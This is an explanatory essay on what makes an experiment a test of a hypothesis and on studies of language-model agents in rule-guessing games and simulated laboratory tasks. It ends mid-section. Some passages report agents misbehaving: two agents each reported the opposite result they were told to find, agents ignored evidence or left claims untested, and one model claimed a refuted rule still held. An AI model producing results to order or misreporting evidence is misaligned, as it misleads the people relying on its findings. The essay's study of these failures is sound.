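# Do language model agents understand what counts as a test of a hypothesis?

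## What makes an experiment a test of a hypothesis

A hypothesis is a claim about how some part of the world works, and a test of it is a procedure whose possible results have different probabilities under the hypothesis than under its rivals. Much laboratory and computational work looks like testing but does not meet this definition. A researcher who reruns a finished calculation, or collects one more example of a kind that everybody expected, will get a result that fits the hypothesis whether it is true or false. Philosophers and statisticians have spent about a century working out what separates such exercises from tests. The distinction now matters for language models too, because they design experiments, run them and write up the conclusions.

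An agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it calls a tool, for instance to execute code or search the literature, takes in the result and acts again. The scaffold is the software that prompts the model, runs its tools and keeps its records. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar et al., 2026) lists the parts that most such systems share: retrieval of published papers, code execution, several agents in different roles (usually including a critic), rounds of revision and a memory that persists between calls. A check in an agent's work may therefore come from the model or from the scaffold. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) counts a system as a research agent if the system, rather than a person, selects the next action in at least one stage of research. Some agents already carry out a whole project,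 from question to manuscript.

### Falsification and severity

For the philosopher Karl Popper, every genuine test of a hypothesis is an attempt at falsification, the rejection of a hypothesis because a result contradicts what it predicts. A confirmation counts only if it comes from such an attempt. In the lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), Popper recalled describing a child's case in 1919 to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings without having seen the child. It troubled Popper that the theory could have explained any case. Under Adler's theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it needs to prove something to himself, and so does a man who dies trying to save the child. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, could have been refuted. It implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly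 out of place, and the astronomers who photographed them during the eclipse of 1919 might have found no shift.

Logically, one counterexample refutes a universal law, and no number of favourable cases proves it. Popper conceded that practice is messier, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, because an apparent counterexample may be a measurement error. The physicist Pierre Duhem, and later the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, raised a more general difficulty, now called the Duhem-Quine problem. A hypothesis yields predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and other theories, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which.

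The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the Duhem-Quine problem with the orbits of Uranus and Mercury. When Uranus deviated from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, calculated where an eighth would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. They tried to explain Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet named Vulcan, but Vulcan did not exist and the error was in Newton's theory.

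An agent whose new training method fails to beat the old one faces the same problem as the astronomers. The idea may be bad, or the code may have a bug. Blaming a bug is legitimate if that explanation could be shown to be wrong, just as astronomers could have searched for Neptune with a telescope and not found it. The agent can test the explanation by looking for the bug, fixing it and running the comparison again. If it blames a bug but never looks for one, it has made what Popper called an ad hoc rescue.

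A falsifiable claim can still get a worthless test, which is why the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo moved the emphasis from the claim to the procedure. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) sets two conditions for data to warrant a hypothesis H. The data must agree with H, and it must be highly probable that H would not have passed so well if H were false. That probability is the severity of the test. When a method is practically guaranteed to find agreement, Mayo calls the result "bad evidence, no test" in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). The extreme case is a tautological check, which would pass whether or not the hypothesis is true. For example, a shopkeeper who wonders whether a scale reads heavy might weigh the same bag on it twice, but the readings would match even if the scale did read heavy.

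Severity differs from probability, because a claim can be likely even when the data at hand have probed it poorly. Mayo's example is the Higgs particle, which physicists thought probable, if not necessary, before they regarded its existence as well tested around 2012.

### The likelihood ratio

How much a result should change one's mind can be put in numbers. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false:

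P(result | H) / P(result | not H)

The odds on H after the result are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Suppose an agent claims that a new training method produces better models than the standard one, and the claim starts with a probability of 0.3, or odds of 3 to 7. The agent reruns the same script with the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) and gets the same score. It would have got that score whether the method is better or the original score was a lucky draw, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.3. Whether a check is tautological depends on the hypothesis, and this rerun does test whether the program behaves the same way each time and whether the agent copied the score correctly.

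Now suppose the agent compares the method with a well-tuned version of the standard one over several seeds. A better method would pass this comparison with probability 0.8, and a method that is no better would pass with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.8/0.05 = 16, which raises the odds from 0.43 to about 6.9 and the probability that the method is better to about 0.87. The ratio for a failure is 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, which would lower the probability to about 0.08. With the extra computing, either result substantially changes the probability of the claim.

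The result depends mostly on the 0.05 figure, which is easy to get wrong because "not H" has to cover every way in which a method that is no better could still pass. Statisticians who use likelihood ratios as tests call them Bayes factors, and one of Mayo's objections to the practice is that it often compares H with a single convenient rival. Seeing one white swan gives an infinite likelihood ratio for "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it is almost no evidence that the figure is 90%. In the training example, suppose there is a one in five chance that the new method had the test questions in its training data, and that this guarantees a pass. The two pass probabilities become 0.84 and 0.24, the ratio drops from 16 to 3.5, and a pass now raises the probability of the claim only to 0.60. Much of experimental design consists of ruling out rivals of this kind.

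### Controls, baselines and held-out data

A control is a comparison condition that shows what would happen without the supposed cause. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, use coffee and blood pressure as their running example. To find out how caffeine affects blood pressure, an experimenter compares people who drink ordinary coffee with people who drink decaffeinated coffee. If the comparison group drank water instead, the experiment would measure the combined effect of caffeine and everything else in coffee.

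Two further conditions check the experiment itself. In a negative control, no effect is expected. Some participants sit quietly and drink nothing, and if their blood pressure rises anyway, something other than coffee is raising it. In a positive control, participants take a drug known to raise blood pressure. If their readings stay flat, the procedure cannot detect a rise, so a flat reading after coffee is uninformative. A positive control partly answers Duhem and Quine because it tests an auxiliary assumption by itself. Hunter and colleagues describe a brain-stimulation study in which some participants who received no stimulation still changed significantly in how accurately they responded, which made any change in accuracy among the stimulated participants hard to attribute to the treatment.

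Machine learning experiments usually compare a new method with a baseline, the existing or simplest method for the task, and the comparison has to be fair. If a researcher spends a week adjusting the settings of the new method and no time on the baseline's, the new method may score higher even if it is no better. Changing several things at once is a related mistake. Ding and colleagues point out that if an agent changes the method, the dataset and a training setting together, then credits the gain to its method, it has not tested what caused the gain. In their survey of the field, they find that agents check that an experiment ran and that a result changed, but rarely check that only the variable under test differed between conditions.

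Held-out data are data that a model's builders set aside and use only to check the finished model. Leakage is any route by which information about those data reaches the model beforehand. A teacher who assigns the exam questions as homework will learn little from the exam about who can do algebra. Mayo describes a more serious case. Between 2007 and 2010, more than 100 patients signed up for trials at Duke University that promised to use a prediction model to choose their chemotherapy. The model had passed validation because its developers had discarded samples that disagreed with it. A student had warned that they kept only the samples that fitted the model best and removed over half of the originals. When researchers at another cancer centre applied the same methods but kept the training and test data apart, the predictions were no better than chance.

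### Chance, power and repeated testing

Even a clean comparison can come out well by luck, and the p-value is the standard measure of how easily that could happen. It is the probability, if a stated model of chance is correct, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one; Etz, in *What does the ASA statement on p-values mean for psychology?*, quotes the American Statistical Association's wording. The classic example comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher, whose *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956) considers a lady who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. With one cup, she has an even chance of being right by guessing. With eight cups, four of each kind, there are 70 ways to pick the four milk-first cups, and only one is correct. According to *The Lady tasting tea*, she got all eight right, so the p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. The hypothesis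 that she is only guessing is the null hypothesis. *Milk, Tea, and Statistics* quotes Fisher's view that experiments exist to "give the facts a chance of disproving the null hypothesis".

A p-value does not measure the probability that either the null hypothesis or the hypothesis under study is true. This is one of the Association's six principles, listed in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016). The p-value and the probability that the null hypothesis is true can differ widely. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) shows that, under reasonable assumptions, a p-value of exactly 0.05 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of at most about 2.5. That would raise the probability of the agent's claim from 0.3 to at most about 0.51. The ratio of 16 in the worked example applies when the agent knows only that the p-value fell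 below the threshold, which includes results far more extreme than 0.05.

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect that is really there. The tea test had little power to detect an imperfect ability to taste the difference. A guesser gets at least three of the four milk-first cups right 17 times in 70, so a single mix-up would have made the lady's result look like guessing. Bayarri and colleagues measure the strength of a significant result as power divided by the significance threshold, which is where 0.8/0.05 comes from. With a power of 0.25, the ratio is only 5, and a pass raises the probability of the agent's claim from 0.3 to 0.68. A failure lowers it only to 0.25, so a null result from a weak test is little evidence against the claim. Ding and colleagues find that single seeds and missing estimates of variation are common in studies by agents.

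Running many tests and reporting only a pass also weakens the evidence. With a threshold of 0.05, a test of a true null hypothesis has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm. Over 20 independent tests of true nulls, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 0.64. Suppose the agent with the new training method tries it on 20 unrelated benchmarks and reports only a benchmark on which it passed. Finding such a benchmark is almost certain if the method is better, but still has a probability of 0.64 if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is only about 1.6, so the reported pass raises the probability of the claim to just 0.40. A pass on a single benchmark chosen in advance would have raised it to 0.87. If the tests share data, this inflation of the false-alarm rate is usually smaller but does not vanish.

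Statisticians disagree about how to account for this. The Bayes factor is the same whether or not a researcher kept collecting data until the result looked good, because the stopping rule affects the probability of the data equally under both hypotheses. Bayarri and colleagues count this as a strength. Mayo considers it a defect that the Bayes factor does not reflect how the data came about, because a search can turn up a well-fitting hypothesis even when the null is true. Which ratio applies depends largely on what one takes "the result" to be. For a reader who sees one reported success and not the 19 other benchmarks, the result is that a search ended in a success, and the ratio of 1.6 applies.

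An agent can search for a desired result using only defensible analysis choices. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey and opposite instructions. One was to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other was to find no correlation. Both had to make defensible choices about weighting, sample, adjustments and how to construct the outcome. The first reported an association (p = 0.0006) and the second reported none (p = 0.855). This is a toy demonstration with one agent on each side, and the findings clash less than the p-values suggest. In the same units, the first agent's estimate was −0.0045 points on the depression scale per unit of vitamin D, just inside the range that the second agent could not exclude (−0.0050 to +0.0060). The second agent failed to find an effect, which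 does not show that there is none. Still, each agent reported the conclusion it was told to find. In data analysis, one full set of such choices is called a specification, and p-hacking is trying many specifications and reporting one because it is statistically significant.

Preregistration guards against this by fixing the hypothesis, the analysis and the decision rule before anyone sees the results. Someone trying a sleep remedy might write down that success means an average of half an hour more sleep a night over the next two weeks. They then can't claim success afterwards because they slept better on Tuesdays. Popper had already insisted that scientists specify beforehand which results would refute a theory, and Bisht and colleagues propose a central registry for all hypotheses that AI systems generate. Ding and colleagues list preregistration, power analysis and disclosure of every test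 attempted among the steps that current systems most often omit.

### Three senses of "understand"

An agent might understand this in the sense that it can state the rule when asked, explain why an experiment needs a control, or find the flaw in a description of another study. Exam questions and critiques test this ability, but they are weak evidence of anything more, because textbooks repeat these rules often and a model can learn the wording from them.

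Following the rule when instructed is different from following it unprompted. Evidence for it comes from runs in which the prompt or the scaffold requires a control or a fixed analysis plan, preferably compared with runs without that requirement. Success shows that the agent can carry out a proper test, though some of the understanding may be that of whoever wrote the instruction. Ding and colleagues describe a benchmark in which models given only a topic and a research question proposed hypotheses that strayed from the eventual finding. The hypotheses came closer only as the prompt included more detail about the experiment.

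The most demanding sense is following the rule unprompted, even when a fair comparison uses up computing time and may erase the gain the agent was about to report. The physicist Richard Feynman, whom Mayo quotes, asked scientists for "bending over backwards to show how you're maybe wrong", and interviewing an agent cannot establish that it has this trait. The evidence has to come from tasks that never mention controls and in which a shortcut leads to a better-looking result. The trace, which is the full record of a run with its visible reasoning, tool calls and results, shows whether the agent ran a check that could have counted against its conclusion, and whether it changed the conclusion when the check did. If an agent tests properly only when instructed, it has the ability but not the habit, and a better scaffold may be enough. Failure under explicit instruction suggests a gap in the ability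 itself. Outsiders often lack the records to tell these two cases apart. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run.

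## Rule-guessing games and the search for counterexamples

In a rule-guessing game, the player proposes cases to try to discover the experimenter's hidden rule. Because the experimenter knows the rule, they can check afterwards whether each test the player chose could have exposed a wrong hypothesis, which is seldom possible in research. The best-known game of this kind is the 2-4-6 task, which dates from 1960. In 2026, two groups published studies of language models playing versions of it.

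### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule relating three numbers. The rule, which they had to discover, was any three numbers in increasing order. The students wrote down more triples and a reason for each, and the experimenter told them whether each triple fitted. They were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. A student who announced a wrong rule carried on until they found the right one, gave up or had spent 45 minutes.

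One first-year student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24 and finally 1, 3, 5. All four fitted, and she announced that the rule was to start with any number and add two each time. The true rule was that the numbers must be in increasing order, so she would have heard yes to every triple she made by adding two. A yes to 8, 10, 12 is certain under both rules, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. She needed a negative test, a triple that would not fit if her hypothesis were right, such as 2, 4, 7. A yes to that triple is impossible if the rule is adding two and certain if it is increasing order. A negative test such as 6, 4, 2 would not have helped, because it gets a no under both rules.

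After hearing that she was wrong, she tried the triples 2, 6, 10 and 1, 50, 99, and then announced three times, in slightly different wordings, that the rule was evenly spaced numbers. She announced the right rule on her fifth attempt, after trying 1, 4, 9, her first triple with unequal gaps.

Six of the 29 students were right at their first announcement, 22 were wrong and one never announced a rule. By the end, 21 had found the rule. For each student, Wason divided the number of triples that were incompatible with the reasons the student had given by the number that were compatible. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the six who were right first time and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong, 15 of whom proposed no incompatible triples. Among students who made a second announcement, the ratio was 0.50 for those who were then right and 0.19 for those who were wrong, a difference that fell just short of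 statistical significance (p = 0.08). The six who were right first time also tried more triples before announcing a rule, an average of eight compared with fewer than four for those who were wrong, so patience may have contributed to their success as well as the kind of test they chose.

### When a positive test can falsify

Psychologists came to call this behaviour confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that the label conflates choosing cases that fit the hypothesis, known as positive tests, with avoiding refutation. The students preferred positive tests, but these can also refute a hypothesis, depending on how the hypothesis H relates to the true rule R. In the table, H is always "numbers that go up by two".

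| True rule R | Relation of H to R | Result that would refute H |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | H is narrower | Negative test only: 2, 4, 7 fits |
| Consecutive even numbers | H is broader | Positive test only: 1, 3, 5 does not fit |
| Three even numbers | H and R partly overlap | Either: 1, 3, 5 does not fit, or 4, 6, 2 fits |
| Numbers that go up by two | H and R are the same | None |

In a fifth case, H and R share no members, so every positive test refutes H. This case cannot arise in the 2-4-6 task if the player's hypothesis fits the starting triple. Wason designed the task around the case in the first row.

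Players do not know which row they are in, but they can often estimate which kind of test is more likely to prove them wrong. Suppose that a share p of all cases fits the true rule, and that the hypothesis picks out about the same number of cases. Then every case it wrongly includes is balanced by one it wrongly leaves out. The wrongly included cases lie within the share p that the hypothesis picks out, while the wrongly excluded ones are scattered over the rest, so

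P(refuted | positive test) / P(refuted | negative test) = (1 − p) / p

If a disease affects 100 people in 10,000, and a hypothesis about risk factors flags 100 people, 50 of them correctly, then examining a flagged person refutes the hypothesis half the time. Examining an unflagged person refutes it in 50 cases out of 9,900, or about 0.5% of the time, which is 99 times less often. Positive testing, which here means examining flagged people, is therefore usually the better strategy for rare phenomena. It fails in the 2-4-6 task because the true rule, increasing order, covers about one triple in six, while the guess "goes up by exactly two" covers far fewer.

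"Seeking disconfirmation" can therefore mean trying cases that the hypothesis says will not fit, or trying the cases most likely to prove it wrong. Popper meant the second, and the two coincide in the 2-4-6 task only because of how the task is designed. Klayman and Ha also describe a 1980 experiment by Tweney and colleagues, who kept the same rule but labelled each triple DAX or MED instead of answering yes or no. Participants did much better while making even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated MED as a second rule to discover and ran positive tests of it too.

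### Language models on number rules

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, had language models play the game with 16 different rules. Each starting triple satisfied four of them. For example, 97, 67, 37 fits "all prime", "contains a prime", "all positive" and "non-increasing". Each of these was the hidden rule in a separate game. Each group of four rules had five starting triples, which made 80 test games. A game lasted 45 turns. Each turn, the model stated its current guess, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fitted the rule. It received no feedback on its guesses. A game counted as a success if any guess was right, even if the model later dropped it.

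The study covered eight models, which count as eleven because three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 ran both with and without thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before each answer. Six of the eleven used thinking mode. With plain instructions, success ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 without thinking to 73% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eleven proposed more compatible triples than incompatible ones, and the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests ranged from 0.14 (about one test in eight was incompatible) to 0.72 (about four in ten). OpenAI's GPT-4o named the right rule in nine games, each time with its first guess, before it had tested anything. In the other 71 games, it did not find the rule in 45 tests.

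Thinking mode raised the success rates of the three Qwen3 models from 6% to 21%, 23% to 34% and 33% to 41%, while their ratios fell from 0.35 to 0.15, 0.72 to 0.19 and 0.50 to 0.14. The models got better at finding rules even though they tested outside their own hypotheses less often, so the improvement must have had another source, perhaps better guesses or better use of the answers. But when Jhaveri and colleagues compared models and prompts within each group, higher ratios went with more success.

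These ratios are not directly comparable with the human ones. Wason compared each reason with all the triples that followed it and averaged over people. Jhaveri and colleagues compare each triple only with the latest guess and pool all turns, so unsolved games, which have 45 tests each, dominate the total. Their measure also misses some good tests. The student who tried 1, 4, 9 had already thought of increasing order, and the triple was a positive test of that rule, although it refuted the rule she had just announced.

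Another problem is that some of the 16 rules are narrow. If the hidden rule is "all end with 1" and the model guesses "all odd", the guess is too broad, and only a positive test such as 3, 5, 7 can show that it is wrong. The ratio counts that triple as confirmatory. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the 1987 argument but treat their rules as generally broad. WILT, an earlier number game that Banatt and colleagues introduced in 2024, reports only whether the model found the rule. Models could try up to 30 triples before guessing, and the best model found the rule 26% of the time.

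### Prompts and training that encourage counterexamples

Psychologists have found ways to improve people's play, and Jhaveri and colleagues turned two of them into prompts. Dual-Goal is the DAX and MED version, in which the model must state both rules at each turn. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick one feature of the last example and test a triple with the opposite feature. In one sample game, the hidden rule was "all even" and the starting triple was 12, −36, −36. Under the plain prompt, the model guessed that the second and third numbers had to be equal, and tried 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6. Under Dual-Goal, it began with the same guess but tried 2, 4, 6, learned that this also fitted the hidden rule, and switched to "all even".

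The paper's headline result, a rise in average success from 42% to 56%, covers only the six models in thinking mode and averages the two prompts. Across all eleven models, the same average rose from 32% to 39%. For the five models without thinking, Think-in-Opposites raised success by about 6 percentage points and Dual-Goal lowered it by about 6. The larger gains were in models that could reason about the instruction before acting on it.

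The prompts also made some models reason at greater length, which could have helped by itself. The smallest Qwen3 model wrote about twice as much per turn under Dual-Goal. But the middle-sized one wrote almost exactly as much as before, and its success still rose from 34% to 58%, so length cannot fully explain the improvement.

A prompt like this shows that a model can look for counterexamples when told to. To get models to do so without being told, Jhaveri and colleagues used a form of distillation in which they trained a model on tests produced under Think-in-Opposites but showed it only the plain prompt. The largest Qwen3, trained on its own output, improved from 41% to 64% on rules it had not seen in training. The smallest improved from 21% to 35%, a gain that just missed statistical significance. When the smallest model learned from the largest one instead, it reached 59%. It reached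 44% even when the largest model had used the plain prompt, so much of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model.

Next they tried the trained models on the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists devised to study how children learn about causes. Some objects, called blickets, switch on a machine. The player has to find out which objects are blickets and whether the machine needs at least one of them, all of them or exactly one. The largest Qwen3 model improved from 57% to 77% without any prompt about opposites. The smallest went from 32% to 34%, a change well within chance.

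Transfer to mathematics showed the reverse pattern. The models attempted competition problems, were told when an answer was wrong, and could try again up to five times. Training on the number game raised the smallest model's final score from 33% to 60% on one set of problems and from 30% to 40% on another, with p-values of about 0.04. The largest model's gains were small and not significant. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that it had less room to improve. Neither model improved significantly on both kinds of task. The mathematics task also does not require the model to find out for itself that its answer is wrong, which is the step that matters most here.

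### Word categories and the relation between guess and rule

Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, designed their games around the distinction that the number games had left aside. The hidden rule is a broad category such as "animal", and the three starting examples come from a narrower category inside it, such as "vertebrate". The player's first idea is therefore usually too narrow, and the player has to test items outside it to make progress. On each turn, the player either guesses the rule or proposes three items along with its current hypothesis and reasoning. An oracle then replies whether the guess is correct or whether all three items fit the rule. The game ends with a correct guess or after 20 turns.

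Twelve models played 100 games each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat and GPT-OSS-120B did best, winning 75% and 68% of their games. Among the models that the study classes as instruction-tuned rather than reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, with 41%. The smallest reasoning models also did poorly, and GPT-5-Nano won only 12 games. Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for the instruction-tuned models. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between the share of positive tests and the success rate was −0.78.

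The same pattern appears within single models. GPT-5.2-Chat's share of positive tests was about 20% in the games it won and 50% in those it lost. This is better evidence than the comparison between models, because a difference in general ability cannot explain it. Still, doing badly could itself lead to more positive tests. A model that hasn't found the rule keeps testing until its turns run out, and those late, aimless tests may be positive.

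To see which tests could have helped, Bertolazzi and colleagues had GPT-5-Mini label how the player's hypothesis related to the rule at every test. For almost every model, the hypothesis was too narrow at more than half of the tests. The share of tests that refuted the player's hypothesis ranged from 18% for Meta's Llama-4-Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B, and its correlation with the share of positive tests was −0.94. Much of that correlation follows from the design, since a positive test cannot refute a hypothesis that is too narrow.

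Two complete games by GPT-5.2-Chat show details that the averages leave out. In the first, the starting items were a thermoreceptor, a lateral line (a sense organ in fish) and a third eye, and the rule was "body part". The model suspected that the rule had to do with sensing and tried heart, kidney and lung, which would not fit if that were right. All three fitted, and the model named the correct rule on its seventh turn.

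The second game began with relay, primary coil and solenoid, and the rule was "artifact", meaning a man-made object. The model first supposed that the items all used electromagnetic coils. It tried components without coils and then gears, springs and pulleys, and both sets conformed. These were good negative tests, but the model then switched to the hypothesis "tangible physical objects", which is broader than the rule. Only a positive test with natural objects, such as rocks and trees, could have exposed that mistake. The model instead tried happiness, freedom and velocity, was told that they did not conform, and guessed wrong.

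Later the model supposed that every word had to contain the letter o, and tested this with chair, car and computer. The set fit the actual rule, which refuted the hypothesis because chair and car have no o. The model then guessed the refuted rule anyway, claiming that all three words contained the letter. By the fourteenth turn, "man-made objects" fit every answer so far, but the model never proposed it. Nine of its fourteen tests in the game were negative. It ran tests that could have refuted its hypotheses, but failed to draw the right conclusion from the results.

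In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, at least one hypothesis concerned the spelling, sound or form of the words rather than their meaning. Its hypotheses in lost games were also 27 percentage points more likely to overlap only partly with the rule. Counting negative tests does not reveal either problem.

The same model played the game and, in separate calls, acted as the oracle, so a weak model might have lost because it gave itself wrong answers. A human annotator checked one test and one guess from each game and agreed with most oracles 85% to 95% of the time. In a regression over all 1,200 games, a higher share of positive tests strongly predicted failure, while an oracle error in the sampled turns had no clear effect. Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that the oracle was not the main problem, and think they are more likely to have overestimated its errors than underestimated them.

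That reassurance is weaker than it looks. If an oracle is wrong 10% of the time, independently on each turn, a game with eight tests has a 57% chance of containing at least one error, but checking a single test finds an error only 10% of the time. The regression must therefore treat many games with errors as error-free, which would make the effect of errors look smaller than it is. The oracle also decided whether each test was positive or negative, and the human check did not cover those labels. The judging is more reliable in the number games, where separate models scored the guesses and the compatibility of each triple, and a human check of 400 of these decisions confirmed 395.

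### From games to research

The 2-4-6 task appears in many accounts of human reasoning, so a model may have learned the answer in training. Both studies guard against this, one by using other number rules and the other by using words instead. But the training data probably also includes the lesson drawn from the task, that one should try to refute one's own hypothesis, and neither study can control for that. If so, the low share of negative tests under plain instructions shows that models can learn this advice without following it.

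It is harder to tell whether negative testing causes success. The prompt experiments are the best evidence, because they change the instructions while keeping the model and the games fixed. They show that the prompts help models in thinking mode, but not that more negative tests are the reason. For QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, Think-in-Opposites raised success from 50% to 59%, while the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests hardly changed. Jhaveri and colleagues also ran an easier version in which the model received a list of candidate rules and was told to treat them as equally likely. There, the prompt raised the middle-sized Qwen3's ratio from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success stayed at 79%. The researchers think this version was too easy for strategy to matter much. Across all the models and starting triples in that version, the ratio and success still had a modest correlation of 0.34.

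The strongest models of late 2026 have played related games. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) consists of 70 short text games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. At least one person beat each game at the first attempt. Anthropic's Opus 5 won 50 of the games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, and 69 when it was given the rules. With the rules, it almost stopped using the sandbox that many of the games provide for experiments, which suggests it had been using the sandbox to find them.

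*Witness* (Ning, Liu et al., 2026) had 18 models draw paths through grids under hidden rules. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 24% of the levels, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 23%. The scores are low partly because a run ended at the first level a model failed, and all later levels counted as unsolved. On a separate set of puzzles, telling Opus 5 the rules raised its efficiency score from 59.9 to 97.8. Finding rules by experiment thus remains much harder for these models than applying them. Neither benchmark's scores distinguish a model that chose poor tests from one that never thought of the right rule.

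Whether findings from games apply to research also depends on what kind of mistake researchers tend to make. Wason gives an example in which the negative test is a control. Suppose researchers think that a shortage of some substance in the blood is the only cause of a symptom. Inducing the shortage and seeing the symptom appear is a positive test, but it cannot show whether the symptom also occurs without the shortage. To find that out, they have to examine people whose blood is normal. Similarly, an agent that credits a gain to its new training method cannot tell whether the gain would have occurred anyway until it runs the comparison without the method. But if the agent claims that the method works on all datasets when it works only on some, its claim is too broad, and the useful test is a positive one on a new dataset. A model trained always to test cases outside its hypothesis would be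 badly prepared to catch that error.

The games also make testing unusually easy. Players are told to test, each test takes one turn, and a wrong hypothesis earns no reward. In research, results can be noisy, a control can take hours of computing, and a test may overturn a finding the agent would otherwise report.

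## Reasoning in 25,000 laboratory-style agent runs

In laboratory work, unlike in the rule-guessing games, an agent can keep collecting readings until its budget runs out without ever taking one that could prove a hypothesis wrong. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists Produce Results Without Reasoning Scientifically*, studied what agents do when a task requires only an answer. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on problems from chemistry, physics and materials science and scored the answers. They then mapped how the agents had connected their hypotheses with their evidence in a sample of the traces. Their most often quoted result is that agents ignored evidence in 68% of those traces.

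### Eight domains, three models, two scaffolds

Four of the eight domains require the agent to carry out a known workflow. A fifth, planning a chemical synthesis, calls for strategy, and the last three require the agent to form hypotheses about something hidden. The table gives the percentage of runs solved at each domain's easiest level, first with the ReAct scaffold and then with the tool-calling scaffold.

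| Domain | Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic force microscopy | Scan a surface with a real microscope and analyse the image | 100 / 100 | 60 / 20 | 0 / 20 |
| Molecular simulation | Simulate a material's atoms to predict a property | 53 / 80 | 7 / 13 | 7 / 60 |
| Adsorption surfaces | Build a model of a molecule on a catalyst | 100 / 100 | 87 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
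| Property prediction | Train a model to predict formation energies | 73 / 100 | 73 / 53 | 0 / 80 |
| Retrosynthesis | Plan a route to a molecule from ingredients on sale | 85 / 88 | 75 / 85 | 5 / 78 |
| Circuit inference | Work out a hidden resistor network from measurements | 73 / 73 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 47 |
| Spectroscopy | Determine a molecule's structure from its spectra | 42 / 25 | 2 / 6 | 4 / 6 |
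| Ion analysis | Identify the metal ions in a solution | 60 / 56 | 6 / 6 | 16 / 16 |

ReAct prompts the model to write down a thought before each action. The tool-calling scaffold uses the model's built-in format for calling tools, without prompting it to explain its actions. Both are minimal scaffolds that keep a running history, allow 20 to 40 model calls per task, and have no planner or critic. The models include Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, GPT-4o from August 2024, and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

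### From a run to a graph

In the ion task, the agent can look up the possible ions, add reagents, filter out solids, measure acidity and hold a sample in a flame. The environment calculates each result from chemical equilibrium data. The sample is limited, so a wasted test leaves less for later ones. The easiest level has three to five candidate ions, and the hardest has 15 or more, some of which react alike.

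Suppose the sample contains one metal, which could be silver or lead. The agent adds chloride and a white solid forms. Both metals would produce one, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. The agent guesses silver. Silver chloride dissolves in ammonia and lead chloride does not, so the agent adds ammonia. The solid stays, and the agent switches to lead. If that is right, iodide should produce a bright yellow solid in a fresh portion of the sample. It does, and the agent reports lead. As a graph, the part of the run that follows the first guess is a cycle of conjecture and refutation:

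silver (hypothesis) → add ammonia (test) → solid stays (evidence) → not silver (judgment) → lead (updated hypothesis) → add iodide (test) → yellow solid (evidence) → report lead (commitment)

Ríos-García and colleagues produced such graphs from real traces by having Sonnet 4.5 read each trace twice. On the first reading, it labelled the hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and commitments. On the second, it drew links between them, for instance from a test to its result, or from a result to a hypothesis it contradicted. A link from an old hypothesis to its replacement is an update. The researchers then searched the graphs for fixed patterns. A hypothesis with no link to a test is an untested claim, and a result with no onward link is evidence the agent did not use.

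| Pattern (% of traces) | All | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence not taken up | 68 | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| No hypothesis ever updated | 71 | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Some claim left untested | 53 | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| A hypothesis revised after refutation | 26 | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Several tests converging on one hypothesis | 7 | 13 | 2 | 6 |

The share of traces with untested claims rose to 63% in the hypothesis-driven domains. The appendix text puts the rate of revision after refutation at 4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, but the table it cites lists 41% and 21%. The headline rates agree with the table.

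### What the percentages are percentages of

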